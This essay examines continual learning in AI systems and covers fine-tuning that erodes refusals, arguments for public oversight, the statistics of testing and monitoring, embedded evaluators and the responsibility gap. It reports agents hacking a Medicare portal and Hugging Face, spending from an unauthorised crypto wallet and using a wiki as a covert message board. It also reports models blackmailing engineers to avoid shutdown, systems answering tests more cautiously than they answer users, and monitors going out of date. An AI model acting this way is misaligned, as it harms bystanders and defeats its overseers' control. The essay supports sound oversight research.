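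Training on general instruction-following examples usually weakened refusals, with median rises in harmful compliance of 15 to 22 points, while training on mathematics or medical exam questions mostly did not. But mathematics raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in one of the eight models, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that the same problems substantially weakened refusals in two others. Repeating a run with a different random seed also changed harmful compliance by up to 26 points.

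The weakened models could still recognise harmful requests. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests using each original model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. It worked almost perfectly in all 138 when applied to activity at the end of the user's request. But just before the answer began, the activity for harmful requests looked more like the activity for harmless ones, especially in the models that complied most.

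Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, similarly concluded that harmless training can weaken the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. After a short round of such training, some of their models complied with up to 85.7% of harmful requests, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Starting the model's reply with a standard refusal phrase halved the rate of harmful answers without changing any weights, so the model still had the ability to refuse.

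### Defences

*DataShield* (2026) divides the defences into those that protect the weights most important for safety and those that filter the training data or add safety examples. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treated the loss of refusals as catastrophic forgetting and tried several remedies. The best was a form of replay in which the trainer stores harmful requests with the original model's output scores and penalises the new model for departing from those scores.

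Repeated fine-tuning is a harder test. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained an older 7-billion-weight Llama model on medicine, then law, then code. Their safety score combines refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias.

| Method | Safety score | Score on the new subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 52.1 | 59.4 |
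| Mixing in 10% safety examples | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

SafeAnchor estimates which directions of change in the weights matter most for safety and removes most of each update's movement along them. In the formula above, this brings the overlap between the new task and safety close to zero. After training on each subject, it also tests refusals and retrains on safety examples if refusals have dropped too far. The result is impressive, but it comes from the method's developers and covers only three rounds of training. Guo, Chen and colleagues found that two other defences, which worked well at first, protected less as training data grew.

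### Accidental drift and deliberate steering

A system that learns from use could stop refusing harmful requests without anyone intending it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant whose users sometimes object when it refuses a request. Suppose 95 out of 100 objectors have a good reason, such as testing their own company's security. If the system learns from user satisfaction, helping all 100 earns better feedback than refusing them, so it gradually learns to help the five who have no good reason.

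Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish this kind of drift from deliberate steering, in which someone chooses the system's experiences to change it. Each request used for steering may look harmless, and the two can be hard to tell apart from the changed model alone. Drift and steering also need different precautions. Limiting how much any one account can influence training makes steering harder but does little about drift, which comes from ordinary users as a group. Regular tests with a fixed set of harmful requests should reveal a general decline in refusals but may miss a change an attacker has confined to one topic.

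### From one round of training to many small steps

Nearly all the experiments above trained a model on a fixed dataset and then tested it. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it "similarly plausible" that the same problems will appear in systems that learn by storing memories or updating their weights. The reasoning is sound for weight updating, because small updates also change weights that many behaviors share. But live data are more varied than a narrow research dataset, and a company can test each new checkpoint, as Cursor does. These differences might prevent some of the harm, or might leave problems that appear only in unusual contexts.

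In the runs that Cao and colleagues followed closely, harmful compliance rose by 22 points, 9 of them in the first eighth of training. Emergent misalignment came later, after the model had learned most of its task. A system that learns continually could reach both stages, and stopping early would do little to help because the system is meant to keep learning.

The closest evidence comes from Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They had two small models write and solve their own coding problems, tested the models' safety every 10 training steps for 200 steps, and found that it declined gradually. The models learned in small steps, but from automatically checked problems instead of from users.

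In another of their experiments, a coding agent saved notes on strategies that had worked. With these notes in its context, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The agent's weights stayed fixed, so shared weights can't explain the drop.

Shao and colleagues also gave leading models invented records of past work, such as customer service, that showed which actions had earned good feedback. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated those actions at the expense of the customer or the business. One customer service agent began offering refunds to people who had not asked for them.

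## The argument for public oversight

Public oversight means that a body answerable to the public, such as a regulator, can set rules for a company's systems, inspect them or require changes. The case for applying it to deep learning runs as follows:

1. Designers do not fully specify what a trained system does.
2. So nobody can read its behaviour off its design.
3. In some systems, behaviour also changes after someone has checked it.
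4. Mistakes can harm people who never agreed to the risk.
5. Developers' own incentives do not fully cover that harm.

Therefore, governments have good reason to oversee these systems.

Most of the argument for oversight works without premise 3, though advocates often rely on it because a machine that changes by itself sounds alarming.

### If the model never changes

Suppose a hospital uses a frozen model to decide which X-rays a doctor should look at first. Nobody can tell from the weights how it will rank every image, the patients did not choose it, and the developer will not bear all the consequences of a missed fracture. These are already reasons for someone other than the developer to check each version of the model before the hospital uses it. The hospital should also record errors, since a new X-ray machine could expose faults that the first test missed, as an unfamiliar camera did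 with the eye-disease models.

Without premise 3, the regulator doesn't have to worry that the model has changed since the test. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file, is enough to confirm that the weights are the ones the tester examined. If the model learned from the doctors' corrections every night, the checksum would change every night, and the regulator couldn't tell from it whether the model had got better or worse. So premise 3 affects how long oversight has to continue and how often someone has to repeat the tests, but it isn't needed to justify oversight.

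### Do guidelines count as a specification?

The obvious objection to premise 1 is that developers specify a great deal. Frazier (2026), in *Interpreting Claude's Constitution*, calls their tools for shaping a model's behaviour extensive. OpenAI's guidelines, the Model Spec, contain hard rules users cannot override, defaults they can, and sample replies to borderline requests. Dozens of employees have contributed text to the guidelines.

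But the guidelines are a target that models don't always meet. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that OpenAI usually writes them to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models currently do. It gives four reasons why the models fall short. Training may lag behind a change in the text, or accidentally teach the opposite of what the text requires. No training can cover every situation. And a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* similarly warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

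*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured how often OpenAI's models comply with the company's guidelines, using 596 test prompts that covered 225 clauses. Another model graded each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%.

This doesn't mean that ChatGPT breaks its rules in one conversation out of ten, because the prompts are not weighted by how often such situations arise or how much they matter. Some breaches are trivial. In one test, a developer has told the model to reply with a single haiku, whatever happens, a user asks for three, and the model fails if it writes all three. But the prompts are simple and everyday, with no attempt to trick the model, so the scores might well be lower under pressure.

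Premise 1 therefore holds, but mostly because of the word "fully". A regulator can also use published guidelines to test whether a model does what its developer said it would do.

### Medicines and employees

People rely on many things whose behaviour they cannot predict from a design. Doctors have prescribed lithium for mania for more than half a century, and researchers still debate how it works. Regulators approve a medicine because trials show that it helps more than it harms, whether or not anyone can explain why. On this view, premise 2 is true but not a cause for concern, since a developer can learn how a model behaves by testing it.

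The comparison with medicines is a good argument for letting people use a model before it is fully explained, but a much weaker one against oversight, because medicines are among the most closely regulated products. Companies have to show their trial results to a public body before selling a medicine, and regulators keep collecting reports of side effects afterwards. Medicines are also easier to test than chatbots. Every tablet of a medicine contains the same compound, and doctors mostly give it for known conditions at known doses, while people ask a chatbot about anything.

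Employees are perhaps a closer match for AI agents. No employer can specify everything a new clerk will do, so employers check references, set a trial period and limit how much money the clerk can spend without a signature. A company can treat an AI agent in much the same way. But copies of a model share their faults. Suppose any given clerk has a 1% chance of having a harmful habit that the interview doesn't reveal. A business that hires 1,000 clerks independently will have about ten with the habit, and will almost certainly notice it in someone before long. If it gives all 1,000 jobs to one model with the same 1% chance, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that no copy has the habit and a 1% chance that every copy does.

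Even developers have to observe their models to learn how they behave. OpenAI uses other models to search past conversations for exchanges in which a user's mood got worse, then judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong. Anthropic reports that its Claude 4 models sometimes took badly misaligned actions in fictional dilemmas, and that the cause was not clear at first. In some of these dilemmas, models from across the industry blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic has since changed its safety training significantly, but it had to test the model to discover the problem and then investigate to find the cause. An outside body could do neither without access to the model, and even with access its tests would have limits.

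### Most models are frozen

Premise 3 is the easiest to exaggerate. Even Wilf-Townsend, who thinks lawmakers should prepare for models that learn continually, accepts that such learning "may never happen" or may turn out to be benign.

That gives sceptics a reasonable case for waiting. A legislator drafting rules for continual learning now would have to guess whether the learning will happen on a company's servers or on users' own computers, and whether a user could give a model a dangerous ability by accident, and the right rules depend on the answers. Wilf-Townsend replies that recent experience makes it unwise to plan on the technology never getting that good.

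The premise is only that some systems change. Cursor's Composer and the assistants with stored memory are enough to prove it, but they do not show that most products change, or that the model in the hospital does.

A frozen model can also become more capable when people change what surrounds it. Goemans and colleagues cite a 4-billion-weight Qwen model that matched much stronger reasoning models, such as a version of OpenAI's o3-mini, when researchers gave it more computing power at the time of use. They also cite Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger. It was the first language-model agent to discover a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's makers. These cases show that a regulator who tested only the bare model could miss what a finished system can do. They are not evidence for premise 3, because neither system had learned from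 its users.

### The OpenAI incidents

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of AI agents taking actions it had not authorised. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June, and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and spent money from it to complete its task. In both cases, the model's written reasoning included the question of whether the action was ethical, but the model went ahead anyway.

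The best-documented case is the breach of an Australian Medicare statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on June 19, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model broke into the portal while researching medical spending and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

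These incidents support premises 1 and 2. OpenAI wanted research on medical spending, not a break-in, and its staff discovered the break-in later by reviewing old records. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Scientific American afterward asked Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research about a version of the objection that an agent told to finish a task is only following orders. He replied that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to do the job.

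The incidents also bear on premise 4, since neither the owner of the wallet nor the Australian government had agreed to take part in a test. They don't support premise 3, because the agents were internal models or models under test, and nothing suggests that any had learned its behaviour from users after release.

The 19 cases also don't show how common such behaviour is. The review that found the Medicare breach covered billions of training and test runs, so serious incidents may be extremely rare. But these are only the cases that OpenAI found and chose to publish, and it could have missed others.

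### Regulating uses instead

Many critics of AI regulation accept that bystanders can be harmed, but say the law should deal with the harmful use. In 2024, Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. On this view, strict rules make sense for dialysis machines and bombs but make very little sense for motors.

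Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made a related argument the same year in *AI safety is not a model property*. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to determine whether the email is for marketing or a scam. A rule that made models refuse such requests would mostly hinder honest businesses, while email filters and fraud laws deal with scams directly.

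This argument is convincing for fraud and for the X-ray model, where a health regulator already knows the harm a missed fracture can do. It works less well for agents. In the Medicare case, the agent was assigned research into health spending, which no sensible law would restrict, and the harm came from the method it found. The agent was also used internally, so rules that apply only when a customer uses a product might never have covered it.

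However, regulating uses is still public oversight. Ng, Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with other writers about where governments should step in, and a person who accepts all five premises could still agree with these three.

### Liability and reputation

A more direct objection to premise 5 is that a company whose agents break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits, lost customers and bad press, which may give it enough reason to be careful.

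According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI paused some of its work on models after the breach and delayed the release of its next one, Astra. Forlini reports that OpenAI also cut off models' access to the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring. Delaying a flagship product is expensive, so the delay is some evidence that the company cared about the harm or the embarrassment.

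The argument for public oversight assumes that developers' incentives don't fully account for the harm their systems could cause. Suppose a $10 million safety check would lower the chance of a $5 billion accident by one percentage point. The check would prevent $50 million in damage on average, so it should go ahead. But if the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, because some victims never learn what happened and others cannot prove it, the check saves the developer only $5 million, and a sensible company would skip it. How much of the damage a developer would have to pay for depends on liability law.

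Reputation has a similar weakness, because the public can only react to what it hears about. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by August 12, almost eight weeks after it happened, but did not email the agency responsible until September 10. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the company also stayed quiet for weeks about agents that had used the site as a message board. In September it published a framework for reporting such cases, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The company deserves some credit for that, but it describes the framework as voluntary, so it could stop disclosing.

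The planned Australian regulator would address this gap with powers to penalise companies that do not rapidly notify the government of security incidents. Notification only helps if the government reads it. OpenAI's email sat unnoticed for about a day and a half in an inbox for tips from the public, and the prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

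### Would oversight help?

The argument also needs the premise that a public body can reduce the harm at a reasonable cost, which its supporters often leave unstated. Without it, the other five premises could all be true and the conclusion false, because regulation might make things worse or cost more than it saves.

In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) doubts that the usual approach meets this condition. Many AI rules sort systems into risk categories and demand more of the riskier ones. Paz argues that companies respond by designing around the categories, for example by splitting a high-risk system into parts that each fall below the threshold. The harm then moves somewhere less visible, while the growing number of audits and certificates creates a "false sense of control". The argument rests mainly on how complex systems behave in general, so it is more useful for identifying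 a danger than for estimating how often it occurs. Paz still wants governments to regulate, but to treat each rule as an experiment, simulate it beforehand where possible, and revise it as results come in.

Others think it is too early to regulate. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, has long defended "permissionless innovation", under which people may try new technologies by default and governments deal with problems as they appear. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy slowly enough for institutions to adapt. They would rather make society more resilient and gather better evidence than limit who can build powerful models.

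Whether it is too early to regulate depends a lot on the measure. A duty to report serious incidents is a fairly small burden on a developer and would produce some of the evidence that sceptics say is missing. A licensing scheme for general-purpose models that learn from everyday use is much harder to defend now, because it would require detailed rules for products that no laboratory has yet released.

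## Testing a system that keeps changing

People who oversee a deep learning system have to rely mostly on tests. Even a system that never changes can fail more often than a test with no failures suggests.

### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose a tester sends a customer service assistant 3,000 requests and it handles every one safely. If the assistant fails with probability p each time, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The value of p that makes this chance 5% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

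p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 3,000 trials, the bound is about 0.1%. (Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.) The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but this test can't show that.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
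| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Most real tests also provide weaker evidence than the arithmetic suggests. Testing 3,000 rewordings of ten questions is closer to running ten trials than 3,000, and a test in English gives little information about requests in Welsh. The bound holds only if the trials are independent, the requests resemble what users will send, and the system stays the same.

Testers' choices also affect the results. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks in June and found that the measurement depended heavily on how it analysed the results. The model was fixed, so learning in use could not have caused this.

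### When the tested version is gone

An assistant that fails once in 10,000 requests has a 74% chance of passing the 3,000-trial test. If it then learns from its users and its failure rate doubles every month, the rate after five months is 0.32%, about three times the bound. The test was sound, but its result applied only to the version at release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative therefore wants evaluations to come with a period of validity and a list of changes that trigger a new test.

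Software that monitors a deployed system can go out of date in the same way, because engineers calibrate it on the released version. A monitor that checks a model's written reasoning may raise alarms about requests the model has since learned to handle, or miss faults in kinds of reasoning the released version never produced.

Retesting a system after every change is feasible when all users share one set of weights. Cursor can release almost five versions of Composer a day, and running 3,000 trials on each would come to about 15,000 a day. But if an assistant keeps a separate memory for each of a million users and updates every memory daily, 3,000 trials per update would come to 3 billion a day. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that there is no complete list of tasks to test for a general-purpose system. In older research on online learning, a system learned a few well-defined tasks in sequence,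 so testers could check all of them after each step.

A company could run far fewer tests by picking 3,000 users' copies at random and sending each one a single request. If none failed, the company could again be 95% confident that the average failure rate was below about 0.1%. But a few copies can be very bad even when the average is low. If 500 of the million copies had learned a habit that made them fail every time, the sample would miss all 500 about 22% of the time. Even if the sample included one, the company would still have to find the others, and each test would mean running somebody's assistant with that person's private notes.

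Tests can also change what they measure. A system that learns from every conversation will learn from the tester's questions, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that it might learn to pass evaluations instead of becoming safer. Testing a copy, or switching learning off during the test, prevents most of this. Neither method helps if the system has already learned from ordinary use to recognise formal, systematic questions, and it answers them more cautiously than it answers users.

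### Sandboxes and forecasts

Since nobody can test every copy after every change, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying behavioural trajectories, or how a system's capabilities and propensities change as it learns. Before release, testers would run many copies through long artificial histories in a sandbox, a controlled environment cut off from real users. After release, a monitor would forecast each copy's trajectory.

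A company might test a coding assistant with stored memory by running 200 copies through six simulated months of work. Testers would script some requests, including attacks. Simulated users would make other requests and react to what the assistant did, and some copies would choose their own next task. The copies would get feedback from fixed rules, simulated people or their own review of their work, and would save notes as the assistant does in normal use. After each simulated week, the software would pause learning, give every copy the same tests of skill and refusal, and then let the copies continue.

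If 3 of the 200 copies ended up helping with harmful requests, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 0.3% to 4.3%. Among a million users, that is 3,000 to 43,000 people. If no copy helped with such requests, the upper bound would still be 1.5%. Each history counts as one trial, however many conversations it contains, so collecting this evidence takes a lot of work.

Weekly tests might also be too far apart at the start, because much of the damage came early in the fine-tuning runs that Cao and colleagues followed.

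The simulated users are probably the weakest part of the plan, since people are hard to simulate. Pacchiardi and colleagues also warn that a system might behave differently if it recognised that it was in a sandbox.

The monitor would learn from the sandbox records. Each record contains a copy's state at one point, the interactions that came next, and the behaviour that testers then measured. A program can learn to predict the behaviour from the state and the interactions without anyone understanding the system's internal workings. It might estimate a 20% chance that a particular user's assistant will stop refusing harmful requests within 50 sessions. For such estimates to be useful, events given a 20% chance should happen about a fifth of the time. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an early version by Eric Bigelow and colleagues, which predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts within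 a single conversation as evidence builds up in the context.

False alarms could be a serious burden. If one assistant in 1,000 is going wrong, and the monitor catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the healthy ones, it would raise 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones among a million users. Only about one alarm in twelve would be real. A company could still use the monitor to decide which copies to test first, but shutting down every flagged assistant would mostly cut off users whose assistants were healthy.

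Pacchiardi and colleagues expect the sandbox to be most useful against accidental drift, because it can show how often ordinary use leads to bad results. They consider the monitor most important against deliberate steering. An attacker can pick a sequence of requests that no tester thought of, and the company then has to notice the attack as it happens.

### Small differences and separate end states

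A forecast works only if similar starting points lead to similar results. In a chaotic system, they soon lead to very different ones. One example starts with a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly doubles it, dropping any whole number in front of the decimal point each time. Starting values of 0.1 and 0.1001 become 0.4 and 0.50 after ten steps, and 0.6 and 0.01 after twelve. Although the rule is known exactly and involves no chance, measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely would extend a good forecast by only about ten steps.

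Pacchiardi and colleagues compare this with the weather, where forecasters understand the equations well but can't measure the atmosphere precisely enough to predict it months ahead. An assistant might be similarly hard to predict if one extra word in a request determined whether it saved a note. The note could change the assistant's next answer, which could change what the user asked next and which notes the assistant saved after that.

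The second obstacle is that a system may have more than one stable end state. For example, a model with one weight, w, and a loss of (w² − 1)² has zero loss at both w = 1 and w = −1. Gradient descent with small steps reaches 1 if the weight starts at 0.1, and −1 if it starts at −0.1. A tester who ran a thousand simulations from small positive weights would reach w = 1 every time and see no sign of the other end state.

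Stored memory could have a similar effect. Suppose an assistant notes that its user likes quick answers. It gives quick answers, the user thanks it, and it saves more notes saying the same. Another assistant with a very similar user might start with a note about double-checking and become steadily more careful. The lender that stopped lending after three defaults was stuck in the same way.

Both obstacles are plausible, but neither has been measured in deployed assistants. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue by analogy from other systems, and they say that how common or severe the problems are must be established case by case. Even a thousand test runs that showed neither problem could not rule them out. But one pair of nearly identical histories with very different endings would be strong evidence of sensitivity, and one run that settled somewhere new would reveal another end state.

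Shao and colleagues measured a gradual decline in safety in two self-training models. This is only a little evidence about drift, and a gradual decline is the easiest kind to forecast. Their short run on automatically checked coding problems was very different from months of use by people, and grokking shows that a network can also change abruptly.

Forecasting would still be useful if the system were chaotic. Weather is chaotic, but forecasts are good for several days, and forecasters take new measurements before the old forecasts become unreliable. Developers could similarly find out how far ahead an assistant's behaviour is predictable, and test it again before letting it learn beyond that point.

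### Learning within limits

Pacchiardi and colleagues call this gated adaptation. If forecasts for an assistant are reliable for about 50 sessions, the assistant would save notes for 50 sessions and then stop until a person or an automatic test had checked it. The user could keep working with it in the meantime, but might have to repeat a correction made in session 51.

They also suggest circuit-breakers, which pause learning or undo it when the forecasts begin to fail. For example, if the monitor predicted that an assistant would refuse 99% of harmful requests and it refused only 93% in the next test, learning would stop, even if 93% was above the company's minimum. The gap would show that the monitor could no longer reliably predict how the assistant was changing.

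Engineers can undo what a system has learned only if they have saved earlier versions of it. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, it knew which release had caused the problem. If a fault develops over two months of daily updates, engineers first have to find out when it began. With 64 checkpoints, they can test the middle one, discard half the range and repeat, which takes six rounds as long as the fault never disappears once it has appeared. They also have to restore the system's stored notes along with the weights, or the old model will keep using the notes that caused the newer one's errors. A rollback loses everything useful the system has learned since the checkpoint, and it doesn't reverse actions the system has already taken, such as deleting a folder.

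Testing is easier when people can read the system's memory, but only if somebody recognises a harmful note. Coding notes weakened refusals in Shao and colleagues' agent, and a reviewer might well have approved each of them.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests a legal version of these limits. A deployed model would have to stay within a measurable distance of the version that testers examined, the provider would log what it learned, and too much drift would automatically trigger a new evaluation. Choosing how to measure the distance is hard, because a large change in the weights can leave the tested behaviour as it was, as with c in the two-weight model, and one saved note can change behaviour a lot without changing any weight. It would make more sense to measure behaviour directly, perhaps as the share of fixed test questions on which the system's decision has changed.

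A more ambitious idea is to check the model's internal features directly. If researchers knew which 50 features made a model refuse harmful requests, software could inspect those 50 after every update instead of trying thousands of prompts. It might also detect damage before the model's behaviour changed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative acknowledges that the tools for this don't exist yet. They would also have to check the right features. The weakened models that Cao and colleagues studied still recognised harmful requests, so a check for that ability would have missed the damage.

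Some designs would be easier to forecast from the start. If the update rule is what mathematicians call contractive, the effects of old differences fade. The doubling model from the beginning is an example, since the gap between two copies that start at different weights halves at every step. But a personal assistant built this way would gradually lose useful old lessons along with old mistakes. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that all of these measures are voluntary, and that market pressure will lead only some developers to adopt them.

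### The case for existing tools

Many engineers would find the sandbox plan excessive because they already have output filters and regression tests. An output filter checks a system's output before the user sees it, and it blocks a leaked card number whether or not the model has recently learned anything. Regression tests, like the ones Cursor runs on each new checkpoint, compare the new version with the old one on a fixed set of tasks.

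Companies are also improving the tests they run before release. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes a way to test a new model by giving it the earlier parts of real conversations and examining what it does next. OpenAI reported that this improved its risk estimates for several GPT-5-series models and made the models less likely to recognise that they were being tested. Before release, the method also helped reveal a form of cheating called calculator hacking.

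This argument is good when everyone shares one model, because the company has a single checkpoint to test before each release and can keep the previous one as a fallback. The main weakness is that fixed tests cover only the faults somebody thought of, as OpenAI found with flattery. Replaying old conversations through the new model helps, but it can't show how people would have reacted to the new answers.

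The argument is weaker for assistants that learn separately for each user, because no single release contains what they will later learn. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that filters will still stop clearly harmful outputs but may miss new tendencies or detect them too late. For example, a filter looking for dangerous text would have let through the messages of the customer service agent that learned to offer refunds nobody had asked for, since each one was presumably polite and harmless. The problem would have appeared in the company's accounts.

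For these assistants, random sampling and readable memory are probably worth more effort at the moment than forecasting monitors, which are still mostly a proposal. Even crude sandboxes seem more worthwhile, because a company can build them with the tests it already has.

### Inspectors inside the company

Outside evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind OpenAI's Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. If a system keeps learning after release, these tests also come too early to catch problems it develops later. In both cases, evaluators need continuing access to checkpoints, logs and the people who work on the system.

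In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun work on those terms. Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the team has six members and that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto what the team publishes.

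METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the main point. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that Anthropic also dropped, halfway through, a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies.

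Before the October announcement, Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and had no authority that the company could not take away. The dropped check partly supports this objection, since it is a fair example of the last point. But METR was free to disclose both the dropped check and the extent of the redactions, which an evaluator under an ordinary confidentiality agreement often can't do. By contrast, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post.

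OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements on November 16 with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study the insides of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

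Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement under which Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, without payment. They can see the models' raw reasoning and ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce may not publish results about models used only inside the company. OpenAI can also request redactions, though its board's Safety and Security Committee will get the full version. Transluce says this is not "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

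The timetable is also a poor fit for systems that change quickly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with a detailed report at least every quarter. That would be far better than a six-week visit, but a product that updated every five hours could have more than 400 versions between reports, so inspectors would have to examine the company's process for testing updates instead of the updates themselves. OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, which leaves out what a system learns from its customers. Companies agreed to these inspections voluntarily, so they can end them unless the law requires monitoring.

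## Who answers for behaviour nobody specified

However carefully companies test deep learning systems, some will hurt people in ways nobody intended. A victim may want someone to blame, an explanation or compensation, and may get one without the others.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines would cause harm for which it would be unfair to blame anyone. The argument starts from the common view that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.

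With ordinary machines, this view makes it clear who is responsible. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for its normal behaviour. If it does something else, the maker is responsible. The same applies to a candle, though people know how it normally behaves without a written manual. Someone who burns down the house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

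A machine that learns in use does not fit this division. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The operator did nothing to cause the delay. The maker supplied a sound learning algorithm, but the lift had since changed its own settings, so the maker could neither predict nor prevent the delay. If responsibility requires knowledge and control, neither the operator nor the maker is responsible.

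Matthias didn't think society could avoid the problem by giving up such machines, because fixed programs can't handle tasks as complex as planetary exploration or medical diagnosis. Human supervision often won't work either, since the machine may be faster or better informed than its supervisor. A machine that learns by trial and error also can't avoid making some mistakes as it learns.

The argument relies partly on the fact that nobody can predict a neural network's behaviour by inspecting its weights, which is true of every trained model. But the lift example also depends on the machine changing after release. If a model stays fixed, its maker can at least test the version that customers will use and tell them how often it goes wrong. Another of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images. It was designed to err towards detecting cancer, so it rarely misses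 a case but sometimes gives a healthy patient a false alarm. Matthias says the designers are not to blame for a false alarm if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand. That may be right, but it is hardly a gap in responsibility, because people knew the risk and chose to accept it.

### The decision to release

One reply is that a maker can be responsible for harm without foreseeing exactly how it will happen. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop because galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a child. Even if its maker didn't expect the galloping, anyone who sells a robot that can change how it walks should expect it to run into people sometimes, and could limit its speed. Similarly, the usual test in negligence law is whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable.

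Matthias anticipated part of this reply. In a footnote, he accepts that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning, but he calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. Yet the maker controlled whether the lift kept learning, what limits it had and how much testing it got.

In another footnote, Matthias argues that statistics don't help to decide who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly is no guarantee against errors. This seems wrong, because people often blame companies for ignoring a known risk, even if nobody could have predicted who would be harmed. OpenAI couldn't have known which users the flattering version of GPT-4o would harm, but people can still hold it responsible for releasing the model despite some testers' doubts.

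The philosopher Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that moral responsibility is flexible enough to deal with new technology.

A company may also take every reasonable precaution and still sell a product that hurts someone. There may then be nobody to blame, even if the product doesn't learn. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, when radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is responsible for the loss, and society shares the cost. Learning machines could make such cases more common, but Matthias's argument probably applies to far fewer harms than he claims.

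### Blame, explanations and compensation

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that there are at least four gaps, and that Matthias described only the first:

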